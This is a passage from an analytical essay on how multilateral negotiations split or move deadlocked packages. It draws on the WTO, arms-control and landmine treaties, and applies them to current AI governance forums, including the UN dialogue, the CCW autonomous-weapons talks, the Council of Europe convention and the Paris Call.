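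The question came up again at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, when India opposed bringing the China-led IFD pact into the WTO framework. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said his country had shown "the courage to stand alone" (Outlook India's *India Opposes China-Led IFD Pact's Entry into WTO Framework*). Ministers also failed to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, almost the only decision of substance before them. Cameroon's trade minister said they had run out of time. Six months later, Cameroon's government told members that most ministers had left after two days, before decision-making began, and that the same had happened at the three previous conferences (Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected, so why all the smiles?* (2026)).

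India had offered at Yaoundé to discuss safeguards for such agreements as part of a wider reform of the WTO. On 16 September it circulated "guiding principles" from which members would work out the safeguards. Experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or only wants to look more conciliatory, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). India is under pressure from its allies, since 94 of the investment agreement's supporters are developing economies and China wants it adopted. But India has not said whether it would accept safeguards before members agree on the rest of the reforms. If it will not, the investment agreement will have to wait for another package deal.

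The prospects for that package are poor. Members are discussing decision-making, development, unfair competition, and basic principles such as equal treatment. They all want to keep deciding by consensus, and Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the October talks as rich in ideas but unlikely to produce agreement. Small delegations complained that month that they could not keep up with the meetings. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) quotes Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, asking "Are we stuck?" and answering yes. On 30 November the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that no area had returned to substantive negotiations. Members hope to have something to adopt at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

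Another group, the members that decided in Yaoundé to go ahead with their own digital-trade rules, now numbers 67. Okonjo-Iweala agreed to serve as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the original text and records who has joined. But WTO members disagree about whether the organization may help to run the agreement. In October the United States argued that she had no authority to act as depositary while members were blocking the agreement, and the European Union defended her (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026)).

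### Did splitting the package serve rich states?

Wilkinson argues that giving up the single undertaking returned control of the agenda to rich countries, which could now negotiate on the subjects they cared about without making concessions on agriculture in return. In the 1960s and 1970s, trade rounds were bargains among some of the members. Only 37 of GATT's 76 members exchanged concessions in the Kennedy Round and 44 of 84 in the Tokyo Round, while all 123 did so in the Uruguay Round. In the Doha Round, developing countries learned to use the single undertaking to resist another lopsided result.

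Wolfe had defended the single undertaking in 2008, weeks before the Geneva collapse. Members had already tried negotiating on agriculture and services separately from 2000, as the Uruguay agreements required, and made no progress. He asked which agreement would come first if they tried again. Rich countries would want services, their trading partners would want farming, and neither would have much reason to take part in the other's talks. A package also protects members from the risk that one country ratifies a deal while a partner it made concessions to does not.

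Wolfe expected that if the round succeeded, the single undertaking would have made it possible. The round's collapse does not refute him, because the separate farm talks have done no better. Members have been free to settle agriculture by itself for more than a decade, yet in November 2026 the chair was still looking for a way to restart meaningful negotiations.

The investment agreement fits Wilkinson's argument less well. He predicted that few developing countries would join deals among some of the members, but they make up most of this agreement's participants, and a developing country is blocking it. Developing countries seem undecided. Forty of the 64 members of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group belong to the agreement, yet in October the group circulated a paper on such deals that covered only how to limit the harm they might do.

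Wilkinson's argument is stronger on leverage. Rich countries give up almost nothing by agreeing to easier investment procedures, so we can infer little from the number of poor countries in the deal about whether they can still get rich countries to cut farm subsidies. The evidence since 2015 favours him on that question.

### Moving to a forum that votes

A deadlocked conference can also send its text to a body with a different decision rule. The United Nations did this in 2013 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires states to refuse arms exports that they know would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. The United States had agreed to join the talks only if the conference decided by consensus. On 28 March 2013, the last day of the conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. Mexico's delegate argued that consensus had no agreed definition and that the conference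 could adopt the treaty anyway. Russia protested, and the conference president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, did not overrule the three objecting states.

Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. They could move that fast because the Assembly had created the conference and asked its president to report back immediately. The objectors could delay the treaty for a few days but could not change it.

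The vote did not bring in the largest arms exporters. Russia, India and China abstained, and of the three only China has since joined, in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would not ratify it. The text still contains concessions that supporters made during the consensus stage to keep the United States in the talks, such as weaker controls on ammunition, even though the United States never became a member.

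Campaigners against landmines left the consensus forum much earlier. In May 1996, states in the UN talks on conventional weapons tightened the limits on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. Austria drafted the treaty, and a conference in Oslo negotiated it in three weeks under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the main obligations applied. The conference refused, so the United States stayed out. In December, 122 states signed a complete ban that allowed no reservations.

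The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. But the ban has been least secure where members face a powerful state outside it. Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a member. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

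The two treaties show a trade-off in when to leave the original talks. The arms negotiators stayed until the end, so they had a weaker text that most exporters could accept. The landmine group left before bargaining with the reluctant states and got a stronger text, but those states had no part in it. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are now weighing the same choice.

### When to split

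A missed deadline is not enough reason to break up a package. The Uruguay Round failed in Brussels in 1990 but closed three years later. Governments were still changing their offers during those years, as Europe did when it accepted cuts in subsidised farm exports. In the Doha Round, members kept meeting after July 2008 but offered one another almost nothing new. Several years without a new offer on the hardest subject suggest that further bargaining will not resolve it.

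Negotiators should also compare the offers with what governments already do. A subsidy cap above current spending, or a tariff ceiling above the tariff a country actually charges, gives the other side little reason to make concessions in return. If most offers in a package are like this, governments lose little by giving it up.

Removing a finished piece from the package is safer when its supporters are not needed in the talks on another subject. Before agreeing to a split, states that want the unfinished parts can ask for something in return, as India did, or write an expiry date into the finished agreement. Both will be much harder once that agreement is in force.

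The piece also has to work without the states that reject it. A country that simplifies its customs procedures benefits even if its neighbours do nothing, so trade facilitation was a good candidate. Farm subsidies are a poor candidate because a government cannot cut a subsidy for some trading partners and keep it for others, so any large producer that stayed out would gain from the cuts without making its own. A group that left out the United States, the European Union, China or India would have little reason to begin.

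## How these methods are working in AI talks now

Governments are already bargaining over AI in several forums, each with its own decision rule. The table sets out four of them.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Consensus by habit, with a vote if any member asks | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
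| UN convention on conventional weapons | 128 states | Consensus only | Two more years of drafting on autonomous weapons |
| Council of Europe, a human rights organisation | 46 members, with the EU and 11 other states in the negotiations | Consensus in drafting, then adoption by members' ministers | A binding treaty with loose rules for companies |
| Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | Each signs or stays out | A voluntary declaration |

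### One paragraph in four versions

In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on technology. In the Compact, the Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and left the details for later. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks on those details in 2025. They wrote one draft, heard objections and issued a new version, without using brackets in the drafts.

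The versions differ most in their eighth paragraph, which covers what the dialogue should lead to. All of them point to the Assembly's review of the Compact in September 2027.

| Version | Who would run the talks | Kind of talks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 2 | Not specified | Not specified | A chapter on AI in the review |
| Draft 3 | Two facilitators chosen by the Assembly's president | Consultations | An Assembly resolution, adopted before the review |
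| Draft 4 | The facilitators of the review | Negotiations | A declaration that companies and others could endorse |
| Adopted text | The co-chairs of the second dialogue | Consultations | "Common understandings" |

The fourth draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* described the declaration as reflecting "common understandings". The final text kept that phrase but cut the declaration. Governments negotiate a declaration word by word and can quote it at one another, whereas common understandings need no particular form and could be a few paragraphs in a chair's report.

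The change of personnel weakened the paragraph too. In the fourth draft, the people negotiating the declaration would also have run the 2027 review, so they could have carried the declaration's wording into it. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the dialogue's co-chairs provide "an input", which the people running the review can use or ignore.

The United Nations' third draft was firmest about the outcome, because the General Assembly would have had to adopt a resolution and could have voted on it. The fourth was firmest about the process, so ambition did not peak in a single draft. None of the versions would have bound any state, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

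Developing countries did better elsewhere in the text. In the United Nations' second draft, the list of topics covered their main concern in two words, "capacity gaps". The third draft expanded this into help with AI applications, computing power and skills, added open-source software to the list, and included a new paragraph asking UN agencies to contribute. The final text kept all of these changes. Europe wanted an independent panel, and the text went from encouraging candidates to disclose conflicts of interest to requiring it.

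When the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had kept its priorities, above all capacity-building. The European Union praised the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The result looks like a small package deal, though the drafts don't show which governments softened the eighth paragraph or what they offered in return.

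Nobody asked for a vote. The United States could have, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

### A vote that filled the panel

Six months later, in February 2026, the Assembly did vote on AI, appointing the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The Secretary-General had recommended them, as the resolution asked. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

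The panel began work despite that objection and published a preliminary report in July. Under a consensus-only rule, the objection would have left the panel without members, just as American objections have left the WTO without appeal judges.

Outvoting the United States did the panel little harm because the panel needs little from the US government. Its members serve in a personal capacity, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and their job is to summarise existing research without prescribing policy. They can read published work without US support. They have no power to make companies hand over unpublished test results, and most of the leading AI companies are American. US opposition would have been a bigger problem for a body that inspected those companies.

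### The Geneva dialogue and its successor

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the statements by Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The division therefore does not simply run between rich and poor countries or between democracies and other states. The analysis finds that one theme, universal access to AI technology and the ability to govern it, might produce commitments.

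The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The resolution lets them write it without any delegation's approval. They reported broad agreement on some subjects, and the protection of children came up repeatedly. They wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

Joris de Mooij of New York University, who follows the process, argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the difficulty is built in. The UN can bring in every country on formally equal terms, he writes, but the breadth that makes the forum legitimate also makes it harder to agree on substance.

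The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the Assembly appointed them on 16 October, so they have about six months to prepare the dialogue and about eleven before the September review. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out that their job is harder than that of their predecessors, who only had to convene a meeting and summarise it. The new chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings".

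The resolution contains no special rule for reaching those understandings. The co-chairs will look for consensus, as is usual at the UN, so one government could hold out for vaguer wording. If the consultations fail, the co-chairs can still write a summary, as López and Tammsaar did, but other governments could treat it as the opinion of two ambassadors. The panel and the dialogue are also up for renewal at the 2027 review. Governments that dislike them will be negotiating the understandings and the renewal at about the same time, and could offer to accept renewal in exchange for a weaker text.

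Secretary-General António Guterres went much further in Barbados on 23 November 2026, when he called for a global AI framework within a year. Al Jazeera reported that he also wanted independent oversight behind it. No UN body has a mandate to negotiate one. The dialogue meets for no more than two days a year, the panel may not prescribe policy, and neither may deal with military uses of AI. The Assembly could create a negotiating body by majority vote, but a Secretary-General cannot, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The year he asked for ends two months after the September review. Unless the Assembly opens a new process, the common understandings are the closest thing to a framework that the UN is due to produce by then.

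### A rolling text on autonomous weapons

Military AI has a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its parties restrict particular weapons, such as booby traps, through protocols that each state may join. For more than ten years, they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts its first three-year mandate. The experts were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations (2025)). These limits protected states that did not want a treaty, because the group could write elements of an instrument but not the instrument itself, and no state had to concede that the result would be binding. At the opening of the last session, the chair told delegates, "Nothing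 less, but also nothing more" (United Nations (2026)).

The chair of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, a Dutch ambassador, revised the group's rolling text after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the first version, from November 2024, and full or partial revisions up to September 2025. Delegations were still working through the text in March 2026, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. They adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September that year.

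The weapons talks used a method similar to the sea conference's, but reversed the burden of proof. After 1978, a delegation that wanted to change the sea draft had to show wide support for the change. In the weapons talks, a delegation that wanted to keep a phrase needed everyone's consent, so a single objector could remove it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes the September report as heavily watered down by those two countries. The article appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the rule itself gives objectors an incentive to weaken the text.

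### Russia and the agenda

The parties were due to decide what to do next at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later 163 countries backed a General Assembly resolution. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) presents this as evidence of broad support for controls.

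Russia first raised a different subject, the speaking rights of observers. The European Union attends the convention's meetings as an observer, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia held up two smaller meetings, on mines and on explosives left behind by war, until both ended without an agenda. It wanted to limit observers to one slot at the end of the day, require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and end the slot if any state complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

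Russia also blocked the agenda of the review conference on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In the climate talks, a majority can in principle overturn a chair's ruling on procedure, but the weapons convention has no such remedy, so a dispute about speaking times can use up a week set aside for discussing weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* describes how a 2023 meeting of the parties had trouble even confirming its rules of procedure. Delegates discussed the experts' mandate behind closed doors.

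Blocking the agenda gave Russia something to trade. A state that does this can later offer to stop, and the others may count that as a concession even though it leaves them no better off than before the dispute. But Russia did not need this leverage, because it could also veto the mandate itself.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 supporters. The headline overstates their support, since Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties to the convention and voted for a mandate, they would exceed both a two-thirds majority of the 128 parties (86) and a three-quarters majority (96), but under the consensus rule a majority could not adopt one.

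Løvold followed the wording through the last two days.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" (in brackets) | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" (in brackets) |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
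| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that delegates reached an agreement. Supporters of a treaty had made nearly all the concessions. Each time they offered a weaker phrase, they could not return to the stronger one, and the states that disliked the new phrase had no reason to accept it. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, but it also helped Russia's bargaining position, because nobody in the room could argue with the ministry in Moscow.

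In the weapons experts' mandate, the choice of the verb "elaborate" probably mattered less than the choice of the noun "instrument". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a binding treaty. The weapons experts must elaborate "an instrument", and the parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia and the United States can each use a veto again in 2028, after two years of influencing the text.

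The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. The experts can now write the whole text, where before they could write only "a set of elements". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might take a more pessimistic view, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding agreement and had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

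### What the two powers wanted

The United States favours voluntary norms over treaty bans. At the conference it proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, but it also compromised on length and accepted two. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, already covers autonomous weapons, and that any work must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote those laws for human decisions, not for machines choosing targets.

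Russia and the United States are also developing such weapons and want to do so without restrictions, according to ABC News. They have a good outside option, because they can keep building the weapons if there is no treaty or if they stay out of one. The majority offered them weaker wording but nothing they wanted on another subject. Neither forum could easily offer such a trade, since the convention deals only with weapons and the General Assembly's dialogue excludes military AI. With only one issue to negotiate and two states able to veto the result, negotiators cut the text back until it required almost nothing of either state.

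### Is the veto worth it?

The case for consensus is that it keeps the military powers in the talks. A treaty needs to change the conduct of these states, because they build autonomous weapons. In 2025 the United States called the expert group "the best forum" for international work on these weapons, and it might not have taken part in a body that could outvote it. The convention's one striking success came in 1995, when its parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The major powers joined the ban.

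The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons than it looks. The lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, so the major powers gave up little by banning them. Autonomous drones are cheap and useful, and the war in Ukraine has shown how much drones matter. The laser ban is therefore little evidence that consensus rules can produce a ban that powerful states strongly oppose.

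Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, writes that the practice of consensus in the convention has turned from an aspiration "to a requirement without which action is impossible". In her account, states once treated consensus as a way to seek agreement but can now use it to prevent agreement.

### Taking the text to New York

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Before the conference, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. States could also turn to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did when three states blocked it. The October resolution received 163 votes, more than the 129 that make up two thirds of the whole membership, although a government can vote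 for a resolution and still oppose a treaty.

The arms-trade negotiators brought the Assembly a finished treaty text. The weapons group has only a disputed report and a rolling text, so the Assembly would have to open negotiations, set its own decision rule and spend years drafting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that supporters value a binding treaty with the military powers, adopted in 2028, at 10 points. They value a treaty without those powers at 4 points if they start now and 3 if they wait two years first. Waiting is better if the weapons convention has more than a one in seven chance of producing the binding treaty. At exactly one in seven, waiting is worth 3 points plus one seventh of the 7 extra points, which equals the 4 points from starting now. But if the weapons spread so fast that a delayed treaty without the powers would be worth only 1 point, the chance has to be better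 than one in three.

After the November dispute over a single verb, a one-in-three chance looks optimistic, and even one in seven is doubtful. Supporters could draft a treaty outside the convention while still attending the expert group, though this would take some diplomats' time. They would then have a text to vote on in 2028 if the convention fails again. The outside draft would put pressure on Russia and the United States only if they cared about being left out, and neither has shown much sign of that.

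### A regional treaty with a loose clause

The Council of Europe finished an AI treaty in about two years. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law was open to its 46 members, the European Union and 11 other states that took part in the talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Ministers adopted it in May 2024. Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

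The hardest question was whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States and some of its allies wanted it to deal mainly with governments' own use of AI. The European Union had just agreed its own law covering companies and wanted the convention to cover them too. In the final text, each party must apply the convention's rules to public bodies and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the same rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it joins and can change it later.

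The convention permits almost no reservations, but this choice has much of the effect of one. A party that picks "other appropriate measures" joins the same treaty as the European Union but accepts a much lighter duty regarding the companies that build most AI systems. Negotiators also left national defence outside the convention and let parties exempt activities that protect national security.

The concession brought an American signature, which counts for little without ratification. The Biden administration signed four months before it left office. Supporters of strong rules had therefore accepted looser wording in return for participation that only a later government could deliver, much as the arms-trade negotiators had done on ammunition. Meanwhile, every party can use the looser wording.

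A binding treaty was possible only because few states negotiated it and their legal systems were similar. But the small group left out China, which had no part in the talks, and Russia, which had left the Council of Europe in 2022 after invading Ukraine. The Council's members make up less than a quarter of the UN. The convention can set a standard for its parties' own officials, but it cannot settle anything between the United States and China.

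### Six countries and ten companies

French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is smaller still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The signers promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), whose headline quotes a safety group's complaint that it lacks teeth.

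Its distinctive advantage is that companies signed directly. Governments in the UN had considered something similar in the fourth draft of the 2025 resolution, which would have let companies endorse the declaration, but they dropped the idea along with the declaration. A company that signs can start sharing alerts at once, without waiting for a government to ratify an agreement and pass a law.

Its wording also casts doubt on the idea that AI texts are weak because many states must reach consensus. Nobody in Paris could block the others, and a reluctant government or company could stay away. The signers still wrote "where appropriate", a phrase that also appeared in the Friday draft on autonomous weapons. A voluntary group whose members do not want a firm commitment can hedge as much as a conference of 128 states.

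The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence does limited harm to the promises in the text. Outside testing can make one company's systems safer even if its rivals refuse it, and an alert about an incident helps the companies that receive it even if others do not. The signers did not try to set a common limit on risk, which would suffer more from these absences because a company that respected it could fall behind Google or Meta.

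## Where AI differs from the sea, trade and climate

The earlier talks dealt with subjects that changed slowly. A coastline's length doesn't change during a conference, and a country's share of world trade or emissions usually takes decades to shift. AI has changed a great deal in less time than diplomats spent on any of those treaties.

### How long the talks took

Times in the table run from the decision to negotiate. For the sea convention, that was the General Assembly's December 1970 call for a conference, and for the Paris Agreement it was the Durban climate conference of December 2011.

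| Talks | Decision to negotiate | Final text | Entry into force | Time to text | Time to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea convention | December 1970 | April 1982 | November 1994 | 11 years 4 months | 23 years 11 months |
| Uruguay Round | September 1986 | December 1993 | January 1995 | 7 years 3 months | 8 years 3 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4 years | 4 years 11 months |

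The Paris Agreement took eight years to negotiate, counting from December 2007, when governments opened the talks that failed in Copenhagen. It looks faster partly because the count starts after that failure.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held through 2025 and 2026, agents could do tasks 11 to 64 times as large by the end of the period. Over four years, the length of the Paris talks, the increase would be at least 116-fold. At the slower rate, an agent that could do an hour of a programmer's work when such talks opened could do nearly three weeks of it when they closed, and at the faster rate about two years of it. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even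 a much slower one would change the technology while governments were still drafting an agreement on it.

Delay made the seabed rules easier to rewrite, because the mining terms had lost much of their value by 1994. Delay would probably make an AI agreement harder to rewrite, because the stakes would be higher by the time anyone reopened the text.

Governments' views of AI are changing quickly too. In the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025) that such shifts undo compromises. The European Union's AI Act began as technical market regulation, but once AI became a political issue, ministers and heads of government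 reopened points that officials had settled, and the act almost failed. The sea conference had a similar setback when the Reagan administration reviewed the draft in 1981, but only after a change of government.

### Two states and a few companies

According to the scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, which together make about nine tenths. Control was less concentrated in the sea, trade and climate talks. Around 150 states have a coast. The 66 WTO members that went ahead with digital-trade rules in 2026 accounted for about 70 percent of world trade, although a smaller group of large traders might have reached the same share. By the Kyoto Protocol's figures, the United States and Russia together produced 53.5 percent of the industrial countries' emissions in 1990.

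The number of companies is also small. The American government's AI testing centre has agreements with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) to evaluate their models before release. A treaty binds states, so it would bind these companies only if Washington passed the obligation on to them.

Advanced AI development is concentrated in a few countries, so an agreement needs fewer signatures, but each of those countries can demand more in return for signing. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the other parties could still bring it into force by winning over Russia. No other country could substitute for the United States or China in an agreement on the most powerful AI systems.

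Other states matter less directly. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and a Dutch company builds the machines used to make them. Less powerful models also spread quickly, because some developers publish them for anyone to download. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists these open models among the issues the two governments have to settle. An agreement between two states could cover the most advanced models for a time, but it would not cover what people elsewhere do with models that have already been released.

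### What members could withhold from others

AI resembles trade because governments can withhold chips and models from countries that stay out of an agreement, much as the United States and Europe could shut out countries that refused the Uruguay package. It also resembles climate, since outsiders would benefit from a lower risk of accidents just as they gain from members' emission cuts.

The United States tried withholding models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic shut off access for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The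 department lifted the ban on 30 June.

A government can therefore withhold a model within hours, but it will struggle to withhold it only from chosen countries. The embargo also made American supply look unreliable. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government had shown it was willing to cut off foreign access to the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, discusses the embargo alongside other countries' growing wish for "AI sovereignty", meaning control over their own systems.

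Whether a threat of exclusion works depends partly on how reliable access is for countries that join. In an invented example, access to American chips and models is worth 8 points to a middle-sized country, the obligations of an AI agreement subtract 3, and building its own weaker systems instead would be worth 2. If access is certain, joining is worth 5 points and the country joins. If Washington might later cut off access, leaving the country with the obligations and too late to build its own systems, joining is better only while the chance of a cut-off is below three in eight.

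Chips are easier to withhold than models because they are physical goods from a few factories. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. The Commerce Department had also just moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. As that industry improves, the United States can get less in return for offering to lift its controls.

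No other state has comparable power over the United States. China comes closest because it supplies rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It restricted their export in 2025, and the two governments were still working to restore normal shipments the following September (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Leicht thinks the United States wants little from other countries on AI itself, but might want help with manufacturing, military bases or export controls. If so, a package would have to include issues beyond AI to attract Washington.

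The obvious gain for poorer countries is access to AI. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Such differences make trades possible. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agencies that police nuclear and chemical weapons already help members with peaceful uses of the technology. The difficulty is what poorer countries could offer in return. A state with no frontier systems gives up nothing by promising not to build dangerous ones, so a rich state would mainly be getting future restraint, or a concession on another subject.

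### Checking what others do

An exporter notices a higher tariff as soon as its goods reach customs. Emissions are harder to observe, but outsiders can check a government's report against fuel statistics and satellite measurements. A developer can train or alter an AI model without any visible change outside the building. Outsiders may be able to see the size of a data centre and its power supply, but they cannot tell from them what the computers are doing.

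Arms control is therefore a closer comparison than trade or climate. Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements, four of which included these arrangements:

| Agreement | How members check | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | International inspectors report to the UN Security Council | An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
| START, on US and Russian nuclear arms | Mutual inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
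| Chemical weapons | Inspections at 12 hours' notice, which a state cannot refuse | Syria used chemical weapons |
| Biological weapons | No formal inspections | Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret programme |

They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need inspections too, and that governments will accept more openness if they think the danger is greater. The United States once rejected a checking system for biological weapons because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. AI companies' secrets may be worth more. Proposals for AI would give outsiders access to training processes and confidential model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), or track chip imports. Leicht accepts that researchers have made such checks more feasible, but doubts that they can make the checks trustworthy enough for two governments that are suspicious of each other.

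Current arrangements fall far short of this. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States and China plan to exchange methods for testing models and to alert each other to serious incidents. This plan depends on each side reporting its own failures. The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

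### Separate circles of partners

In June and July 2026 the United States and China each gathered supporters. The Americans hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, their initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in Washington. Ten new partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, brought its membership to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring growth in AI. Three weeks later China hosted a conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

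Between those meetings, both powers attended the UN dialogue in Geneva, where the United States took part at working level. Leicht had predicted that countries would avoid any process led by China, for fear of losing access to American computing power and models. The 29 signatures are evidence against that prediction, although countries give up little by joining a new organisation until it makes demands of them.

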